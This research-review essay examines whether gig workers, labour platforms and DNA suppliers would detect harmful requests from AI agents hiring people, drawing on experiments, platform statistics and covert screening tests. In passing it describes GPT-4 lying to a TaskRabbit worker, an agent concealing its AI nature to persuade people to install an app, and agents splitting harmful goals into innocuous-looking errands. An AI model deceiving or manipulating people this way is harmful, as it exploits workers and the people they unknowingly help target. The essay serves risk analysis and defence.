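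Mechanical Turk workers who have doubts about a task can message the requester to ask what it is for, but McInnis and colleagues note that the requester has no obligation to answer. None of the experiments compared workers who could get an answer with workers who couldn't, so we don't know whether asking leads to more refusals. An honest answer might increase refusals, while a lie like the one GPT-4 told a TaskRabbit worker might reduce them.

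Workers ask each other about requesters. They avoid requesters they don't know and check reputations on outside sites such as Turkopticon, where workers rate requesters on communication, generosity, fairness and prompt payment. These ratings help workers avoid being cheated, which was Felix Johnson's worry before he joined Luna's shop, but they don't cover whether a job will hurt someone else. When Christin and colleagues looked at worker forums during their experiment, they found that people had rated the mysterious program as legitimate because the requester paid on time and antivirus software didn't flag it.

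### Would the refusals have stopped anyone?

Even if half of all workers had refused the credit card task on principle, the attack would have succeeded. At a return rate of 32.8%, about 46 people in a group of 140, the smallest group size in the experiment, would send back the same card number, for a total of $2.30.

The people who accept are also not a random sample. *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020) combines surveys, laboratory experiments and administrative records, and finds that people who are more willing to behave immorally tend to end up in work that others consider immoral. In an open marketplace, the requester doesn't have to seek out such people, because workers with scruples can skip the task.

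The same paper attributes reluctance to do immoral work largely to a desire not to be involved in it. If that is right, many people who turn down a harmful task have what they wanted as soon as they close the page, and reporting the request would involve them again. A high refusal rate could therefore occur alongside hardly any reports.

The published rates show how many workers completed the task, but not how many raised concerns about it. Lasecki and colleagues describe some workers as "beneficent", meaning that they go beyond the task to help, and identified them by their messages to the researchers who had posted the attack task. In a real attack, a worker who contacted the requester would be warning the attacker, and the card's owner would hear nothing. Lasecki and colleagues suggest paying workers to report attacks and showing sensitive tasks first to workers who have proved reliable.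 Either measure might turn private reluctance into protection for other people, but they tested neither.

### Human requesters and fixed requests

None of these experiments shows how people respond to an AI requester. This may matter less than it seems on Mechanical Turk, because workers there often see little more than an account name and a task description, and an agent can supply both. If the agent doesn't say it is an AI, a worker who sees the credit card task has much the same information as the workers had in 2014.

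A bigger difference is that the researchers wrote each request in advance and gave it to a whole group of workers, while an agent can treat each person separately. It can notice when someone hesitates, offer them more money, invent a reason for the odd instruction, or rewrite the task so that the next worker doesn't see the problem. The refusal rates may therefore overstate how often workers would refuse a capable agent. They may also understate it, if people object more to taking dishonest orders from software than from a person.

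An agent can also avoid asking a person. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Köbis and colleagues found that people were far less likely than AI models to carry out fully dishonest instructions from a principal, the person they were acting for. If a worker refuses a job, an agent could therefore give it to another model, provided that a model can do it. Human refusals matter most for work that still needs a person, such as going somewhere or showing an identity document, but all of these experiments used tasks that people did at a computer.

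The harms were also fairly mild, because researchers can't ask people to help with something truly dangerous. Workers would presumably refuse more often if someone openly asked them to help make a weapon, but a requester with that goal would have good reason to hide it and could split the work into tasks that look harmless.

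## Can people tell that the requester is an AI, and does it change what they do?

As the cases of Vadim and Demir showed, people can recognise an AI without suspecting harm, or suspect harm without recognising an AI.

Some agents say openly that they are AI, so recipients don't have to work it out. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, describes more than a dozen cold emails that reached the news site Futurism within six weeks, with subject lines admitting that they came from an AI agent. The agents wanted money, and one wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20. Futurism's staff were put off mostly by the begging and the odd schemes on offer, which would have looked bad from a human too.

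### Telling a model from a person in text

People chatting by text often fail to identify an AI model that has been told to act like a particular kind of person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 people, including 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site for finding research participants. In each of the 1,023 games analyzed, a questioner chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. Questioners picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its prompt told it to act like an introverted young person who used slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so they could usually spot a poor imitation.

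Newer tests have given mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) ran a similar game in Finland, where the researchers had predicted that people would beat chance. In 36 games, the judges' final answers were right 47% of the time, wrong 44%, and otherwise undecided. But in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people in group discussions with both humans and models told the two apart with 72% accuracy. Both tests were small, and their models, prompts and formats differed, so it's hard to say why the second group did better.

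People don't necessarily recognize an AI when they have more time with it. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 volunteers spent a week chatting on WhatsApp with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The researchers didn't tell them that one partner was an AI agent, running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Software broke the agent's messages into short bursts, added typos and delayed its replies. Some volunteers briefly doubted that it was human, usually because it knew so much.

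On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of volunteers (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four). The partners recommended different apps and gave different excuses, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the volunteers sent most of their messages to the agent and rated it as more trustworthy than the human.

### Telling a model from a person by voice

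Results for speech vary at least as much. Many studies put people's accuracy at spotting a cloned voice between 60% and 80%, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations, and none passed as human. The participants most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, and the least familiar 64.2%. For text, Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from knowing about language models or using chatbots often.

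People did much worse on short calls from strangers. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 listeners the first 10 to 15 seconds of 16 scam calls. Humans recorded half of the calls, and a commercial speech program produced the rest from the same scripts. Listeners were right 37.5% of the time. Most of them mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

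The listeners scored below chance, but the test used only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, so an unlucky choice of voices could explain the result. The listeners relied heavily on pauses, filler words and emotion, and the researchers had written the same "ums" into both sets of scripts.

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 listeners to mark the parts of recordings that they thought were fake, and also found that they detected fully synthetic speech at a rate below chance. The same listeners rated real and synthetic speech differently on qualities such as how mechanical it sounded, so they seem to have heard a difference without realising that it meant the speech was synthetic.

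Many people expect to do better than this. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 56% of American adults were very or somewhat confident they could tell a real video or recording from an AI fake.

### Why a work request is harder to judge

The people in most of these tests were trying to spot an AI. Jones and Bergen's questioners also knew that exactly one of their two partners was an AI, and could compare them side by side. A worker asked to phone a library sees one short message and is probably deciding whether the fee is worth the time. Job postings are also formulaic, so a person would word the request in much the same way, or might have asked a model to write it.

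There is only weak evidence that short messages are harder to judge than long ones. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 251 people compared real online discussions with simulated ones. Length made no significant difference overall, although a further analysis gave some sign that very short discussions were harder to tell apart. It may matter more that workers have no reason to check whether a requester is an AI.

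Workers are also unlikely to use the approaches that work best, because they would be trying them on a client who might pay them. Jones and Bergen's questioners were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried a *jailbreak*, such as telling the other side to ignore all previous instructions. Small talk was the most common approach, used in 61% of games. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective.

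Asking outright, as the TaskRabbit worker did, works only if the agent answers honestly. The models in the WhatsApp study had safeguards that were meant to make them admit to being AI, but one line in the prompt overrode those safeguards.

Even a fairly perceptive worker would often be wrong about which requesters were AIs. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 requests come from AI agents, and that a worker judges both kinds of request correctly 72% of the time. The worker would recognise 36 of the AI requests but also mistake 266 human requests for AI ones. Only about one in eight of the requests that the worker took to be from an AI would come from one, so refusing them all would mostly mean turning down people.

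### What people do when they know

People often say they don't want to work for an AI. In Quinnipiac University's own poll of 1,397 American adults, 80% said they would be unwilling to take a job where an AI program was their direct supervisor, and 15% said they would be willing.

Far fewer people quit in the largest experiment. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with the recruitment company PSG Global Solutions to study 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent called Anna, or a choice between the two. At the start of the interview, Anna disclosed that it was an AI. Only 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 78% of those given a choice picked Anna.

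Applicants knew that a human recruiter would make the hiring decision, which may have reassured them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, also warns that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one family of jobs.

The survey *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026), by the hiring software company Greenhouse, found many more people leaving. Of its 1,200 American respondents, 38% had abandoned a hiring process because it included an AI interview. But Greenhouse counted anyone who had ever left a process, whereas Jabarian and Henkel counted people who left a particular interview. Someone with a 5% chance of leaving each time would have a 37% chance of leaving at least once in nine attempts. Probably few respondents had faced that many, so some of the difference is likely real. Greenhouse's definition of an AI interview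 also covered recorded videos that software scores with no human present, and respondents named these as the biggest reason for leaving.

In *Toward human-centered AI management*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) surveyed 488 people in the UK through a panel company, and 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. They then paid 504 Mechanical Turk workers to take a personality test. Some workers learned that an algorithm would decide whether they had taken it seriously enough to earn a $1.30 bonus, and others that a researcher would. The next day, 73.7% of the algorithm group and 70.2% of the researcher group came back, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also took the test equally seriously.

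Workers may tolerate worse treatment from an AI than from a human. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 382 workers did repeated tasks under human, AI or mixed management. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut pay by 40%, but this didn't harm workers' motivation or sense of fairness. The researchers attribute this to workers reacting less emotionally to being judged by an AI. If people are also less indignant when an AI asks for something improper, they may be less likely to report it, but the experiment didn't test this.

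People seem to drive a harder bargain with an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 Americans play a game in groups of three. Each group had two minutes to divide 12 points worth real money, and any two players could make a deal without the third. Every player was human, but the screen labeled each opponent as human or AI. In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned about 18% less per round. Research Ireland, a public agency, funded the study.

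Most of that gap came from worse terms, since players shown as AI were still part of the final agreement in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for those shown as human. A worker who reacted like this would ask an AI requester for more money but still take the job. The requester could simply pay, as the Mechanical Turk attackers did.

*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) found that people produced more output, but of lower quality, when they knew an AI would judge it. If the agent doesn't notice that the work is bad, a harmful request could fail even though no one suspected it.

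None of these studies gave people a suspicious task and varied only whether the requester was an AI. Chan and Prometti (2025), in *AI as Manager and Job Preferences*, registered a plan for about 2,000 participants to rate job postings that differ in pay, flexibility, type of manager and other features. The ratings should help show how much extra pay people want for working under an AI, but not whether they would be quicker to spot a harmful job.

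### Would mandatory disclosure make workers more suspicious?

If the law required AI requesters to identify themselves, many people would learn something they don't currently know. In Greenhouse's American survey, 70% of respondents said nobody had clearly told them in advance that an AI would evaluate them, and 21% found out only once the interview had started. Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring* reports that 13% of British and 9% of Irish candidates who had completed an AI interview said they were clearly told upfront. Among the American respondents, 57% wanted disclosure to be a legal requirement.

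The bargaining experiment gives some reason to think that labelling AI requesters would make people warier. A rule requiring labels would also give workers a clear violation to report if they discovered that an unlabelled requester was an AI. They wouldn't have to work out what the task was for.

Knowing that a requester is an AI is only weak evidence that a task is harmful. Suppose that one in 1,000 human requests is harmful, and that AI requests are five times as likely to be. Then 995 of every 1,000 AI requests would still be harmless. A worker who refused all 1,000 would stop the five harmful ones but also reject every harmless one, a false positive rate of 100%, and few people who need the income would do that.

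Requesters with the most to hide are the least likely to obey the labelling rule. RentAHuman's labels are already unreliable, so a worker can conclude little from the word "human" on a posting. If all honest agents labelled themselves, workers might take a missing label as evidence that the requester was a person, and so trust a dishonest agent more than they do now.

Labels may not make people more attentive either. Erscoi and Kinnunen told listeners where recordings came from, and the labels had no overall effect on how well they found the synthetic parts. This was a listening test, not a job offer, so it is only weak evidence about workers. The WhatsApp study didn't test the effect of disclosure, because it had no version in which the agent said it was an AI.

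### Getting used to AI requesters

Even if an AI label puts workers on guard at first, they may stop noticing it as AI requesters become common. The share of Greenhouse's American respondents who had faced an AI interview rose 13 percentage points in six months, to 63%. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan argue that people tend to expect the worst of AI managers and adjust with experience. Most of the requests workers get from AIs will be harmless, which would teach them not to worry about AI requesters.

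Godazgar and colleagues found little sign of this, since the earnings gap didn't clearly change over ten rounds. But the ten rounds took at most 20 minutes, which gave people little time to adapt. They also cite research in which people's choice between AI and human partners shifted as they learned from repeated interaction.

In Quinnipiac polls, Americans became more pessimistic about AI even as more of them used it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who used AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. These polls measure general attitudes, though, and the Mechanical Turk experiment suggests that people can dislike the idea of an AI manager and still work for one as readily as for a human.

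Experience could also make people better at recognising AI, as it seems to have done in the speech test, while making them care less about it. Or people could come to see the AI label as more of a warning, if most agents they meet are like the ones that emailed Futurism. Many would then probably delete the messages, and the agents could ask someone else.

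## How much do labour platforms catch?

A platform can block a request before any worker sees it, and it can spot patterns across many postings that no single worker could. Large platforms report removing hundreds of thousands of postings a year, but they don't publish estimates of how many they miss. In February 2026, openly abusive postings stayed up on RentAHuman even though a few simple rules would have flagged them. Well-disguised requests are much harder to catch because most checks examine the requester or the wording, and the harm may not be visible in either.

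### Accounts and payments

Platforms usually start by screening the account. They may ask for an identity document or company papers, and a bank card ties the account to somebody. These checks show who is paying, but not what the work is for. They also don't detect when an agent uses an honest owner's account for something the owner never approved.

Many identity checks fall on workers instead of requesters. Fiverr's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Overview* describes how Fiverr, a site where freelancers advertise services, verifies freelancers who trade as businesses. The checks are meant to comply with a European Union law on online platforms and to protect clients, and the overview describes no similar check on clients. RentAHuman also tells requesters to look at a person's profile verification before choosing them. Checking workers helps requesters worried about being cheated, but does nothing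 about a requester who means harm.

Some platforms check requesters. RentAHuman requires verification before an account can create an API key, the code that lets software post tasks. Each account can have ten active keys. humanpages, software that connects AI agents to another marketplace for hiring people, activates agents automatically but limits them to 15 jobs a day. Verification is optional and earns an agent a trust badge. Upwork (2026), a large freelance marketplace, reports that since 2025 it has required high-risk clients to complete extra verification before contacting freelancers.

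Account checks can also be crude. When the lawyer who wrote about RentAHuman for JURIST signed up from Iran, the site showed a notice during registration that paid tasks weren't available there. The filter used only the country, so it turned away someone who was merely curious.

Payment checks can miss a task if the worker does it before anyone pays. In Mehta and Deshkumar's RentAHuman study, one of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid, but still gained a follower. The researchers suspect this was common, because 35 of the 37 postings marked as completed had no worker recorded as hired. However, some of those requesters may have closed a posting they no longer needed.

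### The text of the posting

Upwork uses language models to check every new job post against its policies. According to Upwork's *Building the World's Most Trusted Work Marketplace*, the company aims to remove illegitimate posts within seconds, before any freelancer sees them. Terac, a marketplace open to AI agents, describes a stricter process in its *Opportunity Policy* (2026). Its software checks each posting before it goes live and again whenever the requester changes it, and a posting doesn't go live if the check can't run.

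Terac's software checks what participants see, including the description, instructions, links and screening questions, but none of these contains the requester's plan. Terac bans stalking and harmful deception but allows site inspections, mystery shopping and physical verification. A request to phone a library and confirm its opening hours would easily fit among the allowed tasks. JURIST's lawyer describes a harder case, in which an agent works out someone's daily routine by asking different workers for one ordinary fact each. Each posting could describe its task accurately without revealing what the answers were for. Requesters can also get past simple rules by rewording a request.

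Some platforms ban a whole type of task, which avoids having to judge each task's purpose. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids tasks that require workers to register at another website. That would rule out the email-account jobs on RentAHuman, whatever the requester wanted the accounts for. It would also rule out a harmless job testing a company's sign-up page.

Toloka is another site for small online tasks. For some data-collection jobs, its *Guidelines for posting compliant tasks* requires the requester to name a real organisation and state the purpose in the task itself. A requester can lie, but workers can try to check these details, and a lie gives the platform a clear reason to close the account.

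When Terac rejects a posting, it tells the requester that the posting violates its policy, charges nothing, and lets them edit and resubmit it. This is fair to someone who worded an honest request badly, but it also lets a dishonest requester easily try again. Terac can suspend access after repeated or severe violations, and how much screening helps depends partly on how quickly it does so.

### Messages and linked files

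After a worker replies, a requester may reveal more than it did in the posting. Upwork's software scans messages for signs of fraud. If someone tries to move payment off the platform or send malware, the software blocks the message and passes the account to a human reviewer.

The platform can no longer monitor a conversation once it moves to another service, such as WhatsApp, so an attempt to move it is in itself a useful warning. In the RentAHuman sample, a rule for detecting payment or contact outside the platform flagged 18 postings, and Mehta and Deshkumar judged all 18 relevant to security.

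The harm may also be in a file that the posting only points to. Steiner's *The Rise of Criminal Bounties on Emerging Hiring Platforms* describes a developer who was offered what looked like an ordinary software job, apparently through RentAHuman. The aim was to get the developer to run a collection of code on their own computer. A check on the job's wording would not cover that code. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish the organised crime that Steiner suspects.

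### Behaviour over time

A platform can compare a posting with everything else the account has done. Mehta and Deshkumar found one agent account that had posted 20 tasks under three display names, with a median gap of 28 seconds between postings. Among postings made through the programming interfaces, 42% of consecutive pairs were less than a minute apart, compared with 17% of pairs from the ordinary website.

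Timing like this is good evidence that software is posting the tasks, but that is hardly suspicious on a marketplace built for AI agents. The same timing is more suspicious on Upwork, which began automatically detecting unauthorised bots in 2025.

Other patterns are more direct signs of misconduct. Upwork warns clients who repeatedly close jobs without hiring anyone, and blocks them if they continue. A similar rule at RentAHuman might have caught the requester who wanted free Instagram followers, even though nothing in the posting revealed the trick. However, a platform can connect a series of harmful errands only if it recognises that the accounts behind them are related, and it can't see errands posted on other sites.

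### Worker reports and human review

Upwork received 240,800 reports from users in 2025 and acted on 79,976 of them, about a third. The median report took 22 minutes to review. In 2024, Upwork received more than twice as many reports, 501,480, and acted on 199,019. The drop could mean that fewer bad postings reached people or that people reported less of what they saw. Upwork's other figures show less exposure to scams, which favours the first explanation.

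About 37% of the 2025 reports concerned scams and fraud. Only about 0.02%, or roughly 50 reports, concerned risks to public security. Such requests may be very rare on Upwork, or workers may rarely recognise them.

Users don't always report honestly, either. Fiverr's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report 2024* estimates that the company blocked 314 users in the EU for misusing its reporting tools, for instance by repeatedly reporting the same thing.

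Human reviewers settle many of the uncertain cases. Of the job-post takedowns that Upwork's models proposed in 2025, people reviewed 62.8% and software enforced the rest. In an older blog post, MTurk reported that investigators reviewed 99% of detected suspicious activity within 18 hours. That is quick for an investigation, but a small task can be finished much sooner. The TaskRabbit worker hired by GPT-4 had the account ready in about 15 minutes, so a review would often end after the requester had received the work.

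Reviewers can check an account's history and ask the requester for an explanation, which a worker may feel awkward doing. But if the account is new and the explanation is plausible, a reviewer looking at the library posting knows little more than the worker asked to make the call.

### What got through at RentAHuman

Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded the postings publicly visible on RentAHuman on February 20, 2026, about two weeks after the site opened. Of the 303 postings, 52 came in with an API key and 47 through a connector designed for AI agents. The two researchers separately marked which postings were relevant to security, then sorted those into six kinds of abuse.

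| Kind of abuse | Postings | Example | Pay per worker in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | Create email and phone-service accounts, with places for up to 100 workers | $12–15 |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | Attend job interviews under another person's profile | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Photograph a glacier with location data attached | $10 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account, with places for up to 500 workers | $1 |
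| Getting around login codes | 1 | Help with one-time passwords | $60 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Register at a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link | $3–5 |

Workers didn't avoid these jobs. One account-creation posting drew 87 applications from 841 views, and the request for help with one-time passwords drew 79, both well above the sample's median of 29. Applying isn't the same as doing the work, and requesters on the site hired very few applicants. Still, a requester who wanted a hundred fake accounts could easily have found willing people.

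Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that the site appeared to have no content moderation. Postings that openly asked for 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed up for their full duration, and several problematic postings carried its "certified" badge.

However, the download left out hidden and deleted postings, so the study can't show what share of abusive postings the site blocked. It does show that moderation, if there was any, missed obvious cases.

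There is little public sign that RentAHuman has improved since then. In December 2026 its home page invited requesters to "post anything" and described worker verification, proof of completion and payments held until the requester approves the work. It didn't mention reviewing postings, though the site may screen them without advertising it. The verification requirement for API keys is a check on requesters, but it may already have existed in February.

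### Would simple rules have helped?

Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules to test whether basic screening would have caught the abuse. Most matched words associated with activities such as account creation, password sharing, impersonation or payment outside the platform. One matched postings that offered many places at a low price. Together the rules flagged 52 of the 303 postings. The researchers had judged 51 of those 52 relevant to security and one harmless.

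The rules caught all 51 relevant postings and wrongly flagged one of the other 252, a false positive rate of 0.4%. But the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the postings and then tested them on the same postings. The rules would almost certainly do worse in a fair test on new postings.

The labels weren't fully independent of the rules either. One researcher had considered two of the flagged postings borderline. After the rules flagged them, the researchers looked again and counted both as relevant to security. They also left obvious test postings and spam out of the false positives.

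A bigger problem is that the six kinds of abuse add up to only 35 postings, yet the rules are credited with 51 correct flags. The rule about many places at a low price supposedly accounts for 34 of these, but it could have matched at most 30 of the 35 classified postings, because the other five offered only a single place. So at least some of the correct flags must be on postings that the researchers never assigned to any kind of abuse.

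If only the 35 classified postings were abusive, 17 of the 52 flags were wrong and the false positive rate was 6.3%, about 16 times the paper's figure of 0.4%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so its figure is best treated as a low estimate.

"Relevant to security" is also a broader label than "harmful". It covered a request to meet someone outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. The request shows that an agent can send a stranger to a particular place at a particular time, but the errand itself looks harmless. A platform that blocked everything with this label would lose some legitimate business.

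Other figures in the paper are inconsistent. It gives the total number of applications as 50,953 in one place and 29,953 in another. It also reports 24 disagreements between the researchers and an agreement score (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) of 0.86, but with about a sixth of postings marked as relevant, 24 disagreements would give a score in the 0.70s. Neither mistake undermines the main finding that some plainly abusive postings were online and a short list of keywords would have found them.

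The study also can't show how many of these requests came from AI agents acting alone, because a person can post with an API key and software can operate the ordinary website. The site labelled almost every posting "human", so its label didn't help. Two of the most blatant postings, the email-account job with 87 applications and the interview job, came through the ordinary website, so people may well have written them.

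### Abuse on older platforms

People were hiring strangers for abusive tasks long before AI agents could. Mehta and Deshkumar cite Motoyama and colleagues (2011) and Wang and colleagues (2012) for an estimate that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating accounts, solving CAPTCHAs or manipulating social media. They also cite Thomas and colleagues (2013), who found that merchants selling ready-made accounts had registered 10–20% of Twitter accounts later flagged as spam.

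By comparison, 17% of the RentAHuman postings were relevant to security if the 51 flags counted as correct are right, and about 12% if only the classified postings count. The studies defined abuse differently, so the comparison doesn't show that RentAHuman had less of it. Together, the results suggest that a lightly moderated marketplace will attract a good deal of abusive work whether or not its customers are AIs.

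### What the removal figures show

The large platforms now remove job posts in large numbers, and no public evidence suggests that RentAHuman does so on a similar scale. Upwork removed 827,265 job posts and suspended 184,914 accounts in 2024. In 2025 its users published more than two million job posts, and new detection systems blocked about 553,600 potential scam jobs before they were published.

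Upwork blocked about 40.5 million potential scam messages in 2025, more than three times the number of messages its users exchanged. Totals like this don't measure how much Upwork missed. A platform's count can rise because its screening improves or because attackers try more often, and one persistent spammer can add a lot to it.

Upwork's automated systems had already detected 87% of the job posts that users reported and the company acted on, according to a 2024 figure. This is the nearest thing to a published detection rate. If users' reports were a random sample of all bad posts, it would suggest that the software catches about 87% of them.

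Reports aren't a random sample, though. Users report postings that look wrong to them, and software trained on past violations will tend to find the same ones. A harmful request that looks ordinary may escape both and be left out of the calculation. Users had also seen the postings in that 87%, so early detection didn't always prevent exposure.

In 2025 Upwork improved the language models that screen its job posts, and they found nearly 40,000 violating jobs that no other model or reporting channel had detected. That is equivalent to roughly 2% of the year's job posts. Many were probably minor violations, but the result shows that even a platform with extensive screening can miss a large number of them.

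Upwork also reports that offers from malicious clients fell by more than 91% in 2025. However, most of the abuse it describes is fraud against the platform's own users, and systems built to catch that fraud may miss requests that harm a third party.

Fiverr's figures are even less informative about requesters. Between February 17 and December 31, 2024, it blocked 845,361 users in the EU for account violations and rejected 44,086 listings for prohibited services. But the listings are offers from sellers, and Fiverr publishes no count of harmful requests from buyers. Fiverr also took down 1,179 offers involving fake documents, so a requester looking for illegal help could sometimes find someone advertising it. Fiverr's *Impact Report 2025* describes similar methods but gives no removal totals.

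Successful appeals show that the platforms also suspend or block some users by mistake. In 2024 Upwork approved 4,054 of 9,894 appeals against permanent suspensions, or 41%. Fiverr reversed 1,150 of 6,825 appealed decisions to block users, or 17%. Neither figure is a false positive rate, because many users never appeal and some appeals succeed when the user supplies new information. About 96% of successful appeals against temporary suspensions at Upwork in 2024 succeeded because the user had completed a required step.

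### When harmful postings are rare

Even a good screening rule produces mostly false alarms if very few postings are harmful. Suppose that one posting in 1,000 is harmful, and that a rule has a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.4%. In a million postings:

- 1,000 are harmful, and the rule flags 800 of them.
- 999,000 are harmless, and the rule flags 3,996 of them.

Only 800 of the 4,796 flags are correct, or about 17%. If the platform automatically removed every flagged posting, it would take down five harmless postings for each harmful one and still miss 200 harmful postings.

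The same rule looks much better where abuse is common, as it was in the RentAHuman sample:

| Share of postings that are harmful | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 17 in 100 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% |

The seven rules' near-perfect record therefore wouldn't hold in a marketplace with fewer harmful postings, even if their error rates stayed the same. If one posting in 1,000 were harmful, only about 1% of flags would be correct at the higher false positive rate of 6.3%.

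"Accuracy" is also hard to interpret when harmful accounts are rare. Upwork requires the automated models that permanently block accounts to maintain at least 95% accuracy. This is a demanding standard if it means that 95% of blocks are correct. But if it means that 95% of all decisions are correct, a model that never blocked anyone would easily pass, because nearly all accounts are harmless.

The usual remedy is to have people review the flags. At two million postings a year, about the volume on Upwork, the rule with a 0.4% false positive rate would produce about 26 flags a day, which is few compared with the average of about 660 user reports a day Upwork handled in 2025. At a 6.3% false positive rate, there would be about 350 flags a day, nearly all of them false alarms.

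Suppose reviewers correctly judge 90% of the harmful postings the software flags and 90% of the harmless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated to the software's. The share of removals that are correct then rises from 17% to 64%, but the share of harmful postings removed falls from 80% to 72%, because reviewers approve some that the software had flagged. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because an innocent-sounding explanation can mislead both the software and the reviewer.

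The most dangerous requests are presumably the rarest, which makes them very hard for reviewers to catch. If one posting in 100,000 were harmful, a reviewer who handled ten flags a day would see a genuine case about once every 50 working days. A reviewer who has approved 500 harmless postings in a row may not look closely at the next one.

A platform can reduce the harm from false alarms by asking for more information before it removes anything. Upwork's extra verification for high-risk clients works roughly this way, and laboratories and DNA makers also check some of their customers. Questioning takes only a little of an honest requester's time, so a platform can question far more people than it could reasonably ban. But the answers help only if somebody checks them, and a requester with a real company behind it may still give satisfactory answers.

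## Do specialist suppliers notice more than gig workers?

The plans that most worry safety researchers need things that gig workers can't provide, such as custom DNA, radioactive material or experiments in a proper laboratory. Covert tests of two of the trades that supply these have so far given little evidence that specialist suppliers catch far more suspicious requests than gig workers do, even though the suppliers employ experts, check at least some of their customers and may work under a licensing law. In the largest test, 36 of 38 DNA makers shipped what an undercover buyer had ordered.

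### What a specialist can see

A DNA synthesis company makes DNA from a sequence the customer sends. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, argues that such an order reveals much more about intent than a purchase of ordinary lab equipment. The company knows who is ordering and exactly what they want, and software can compare the sequence with those of known viruses and toxins. In this respect, the company is more like Demir, the student who found malware in a proposed code change, than like someone asked to phone a library.

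Gene-length DNA also has few sellers. According to the essay, roughly 200 companies worldwide make it, far fewer than the number of people for hire on RentAHuman. If one company turns down a requester, the requester has fewer others to try.

Specialist suppliers also charge enough to afford checks. In a study that the essay cites, vetting a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, while a gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210. For a $10 errand, human review would cost more than the job itself, so nobody would pay for it.

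But specialists are used to secrecy. A biotechnology company may not want its suppliers to know what it is developing, so a vague answer about the purpose of an order isn't necessarily suspicious. Specialists may also rely on a licence or a university affiliation instead of judging the request themselves. A supplier can know a lot about DNA and still not know whether a buyer is legitimate. Esvelt (2024), in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, told a US Senate committee that DNA makers don't want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised buyers, but have no one to tell them which researchers and projects are legitimate.

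A specialist may also see only its own part of a project. A contract laboratory, which runs experiments for paying clients, might do one step and never learn about the others. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that DNA companies share information because no company can detect certain suspicious patterns alone. Labour platforms have the same problem because they can't see errands posted on other sites.

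### Thirty-eight DNA makers

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and two students ran the test of DNA makers with the FBI's approval. *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) describes orders to 38 companies for DNA from the 1918 influenza virus or the gene for ricin, a poison. Esvelt testified that 36 of the 38 companies shipped the DNA.

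Quillette's *AI and the Bioweapon Threat* (2026) reports that only one company detected a potential hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval, a detection rate of about 3%. If the other company that didn't ship was also suspicious, the rate would still be only about 5%.

Thirteen of the companies belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen their orders. Twelve of those thirteen shipped, as did 24 of the 25 non-members. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from membership, but a large one should have been visible.

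These figures cover what the companies shipped, which may differ from what their staff noticed. As Esvelt told the senators, everything the companies did was legal, so no rule required an uneasy employee to stop the order. The Mechanical Turk experiments have the same limitation.

The test also covered one team's approach at one time. The University of Nebraska Medical Center quotes the researchers as describing "lightly disguised orders" and screening practices from October 2023. If many companies shared a weakness, their 38 decisions are weaker evidence than 38 independent tests would be. However, the light disguise suggests that the result didn't depend on unusual skill at deception, and a more careful buyer might have done at least as well.

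The researchers didn't report placing matching harmless orders, so there is no false positive rate to go with the detection rate.

IFP calls the methodology of what appears to be the same study "hotly debated", but reports that several unpublished studies support the general finding that screening is inadequate. IFP's writers worked on one of these studies and reviewed evidence from two others. The studies are unpublished partly to avoid exposing specific weaknesses. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check the numbers.

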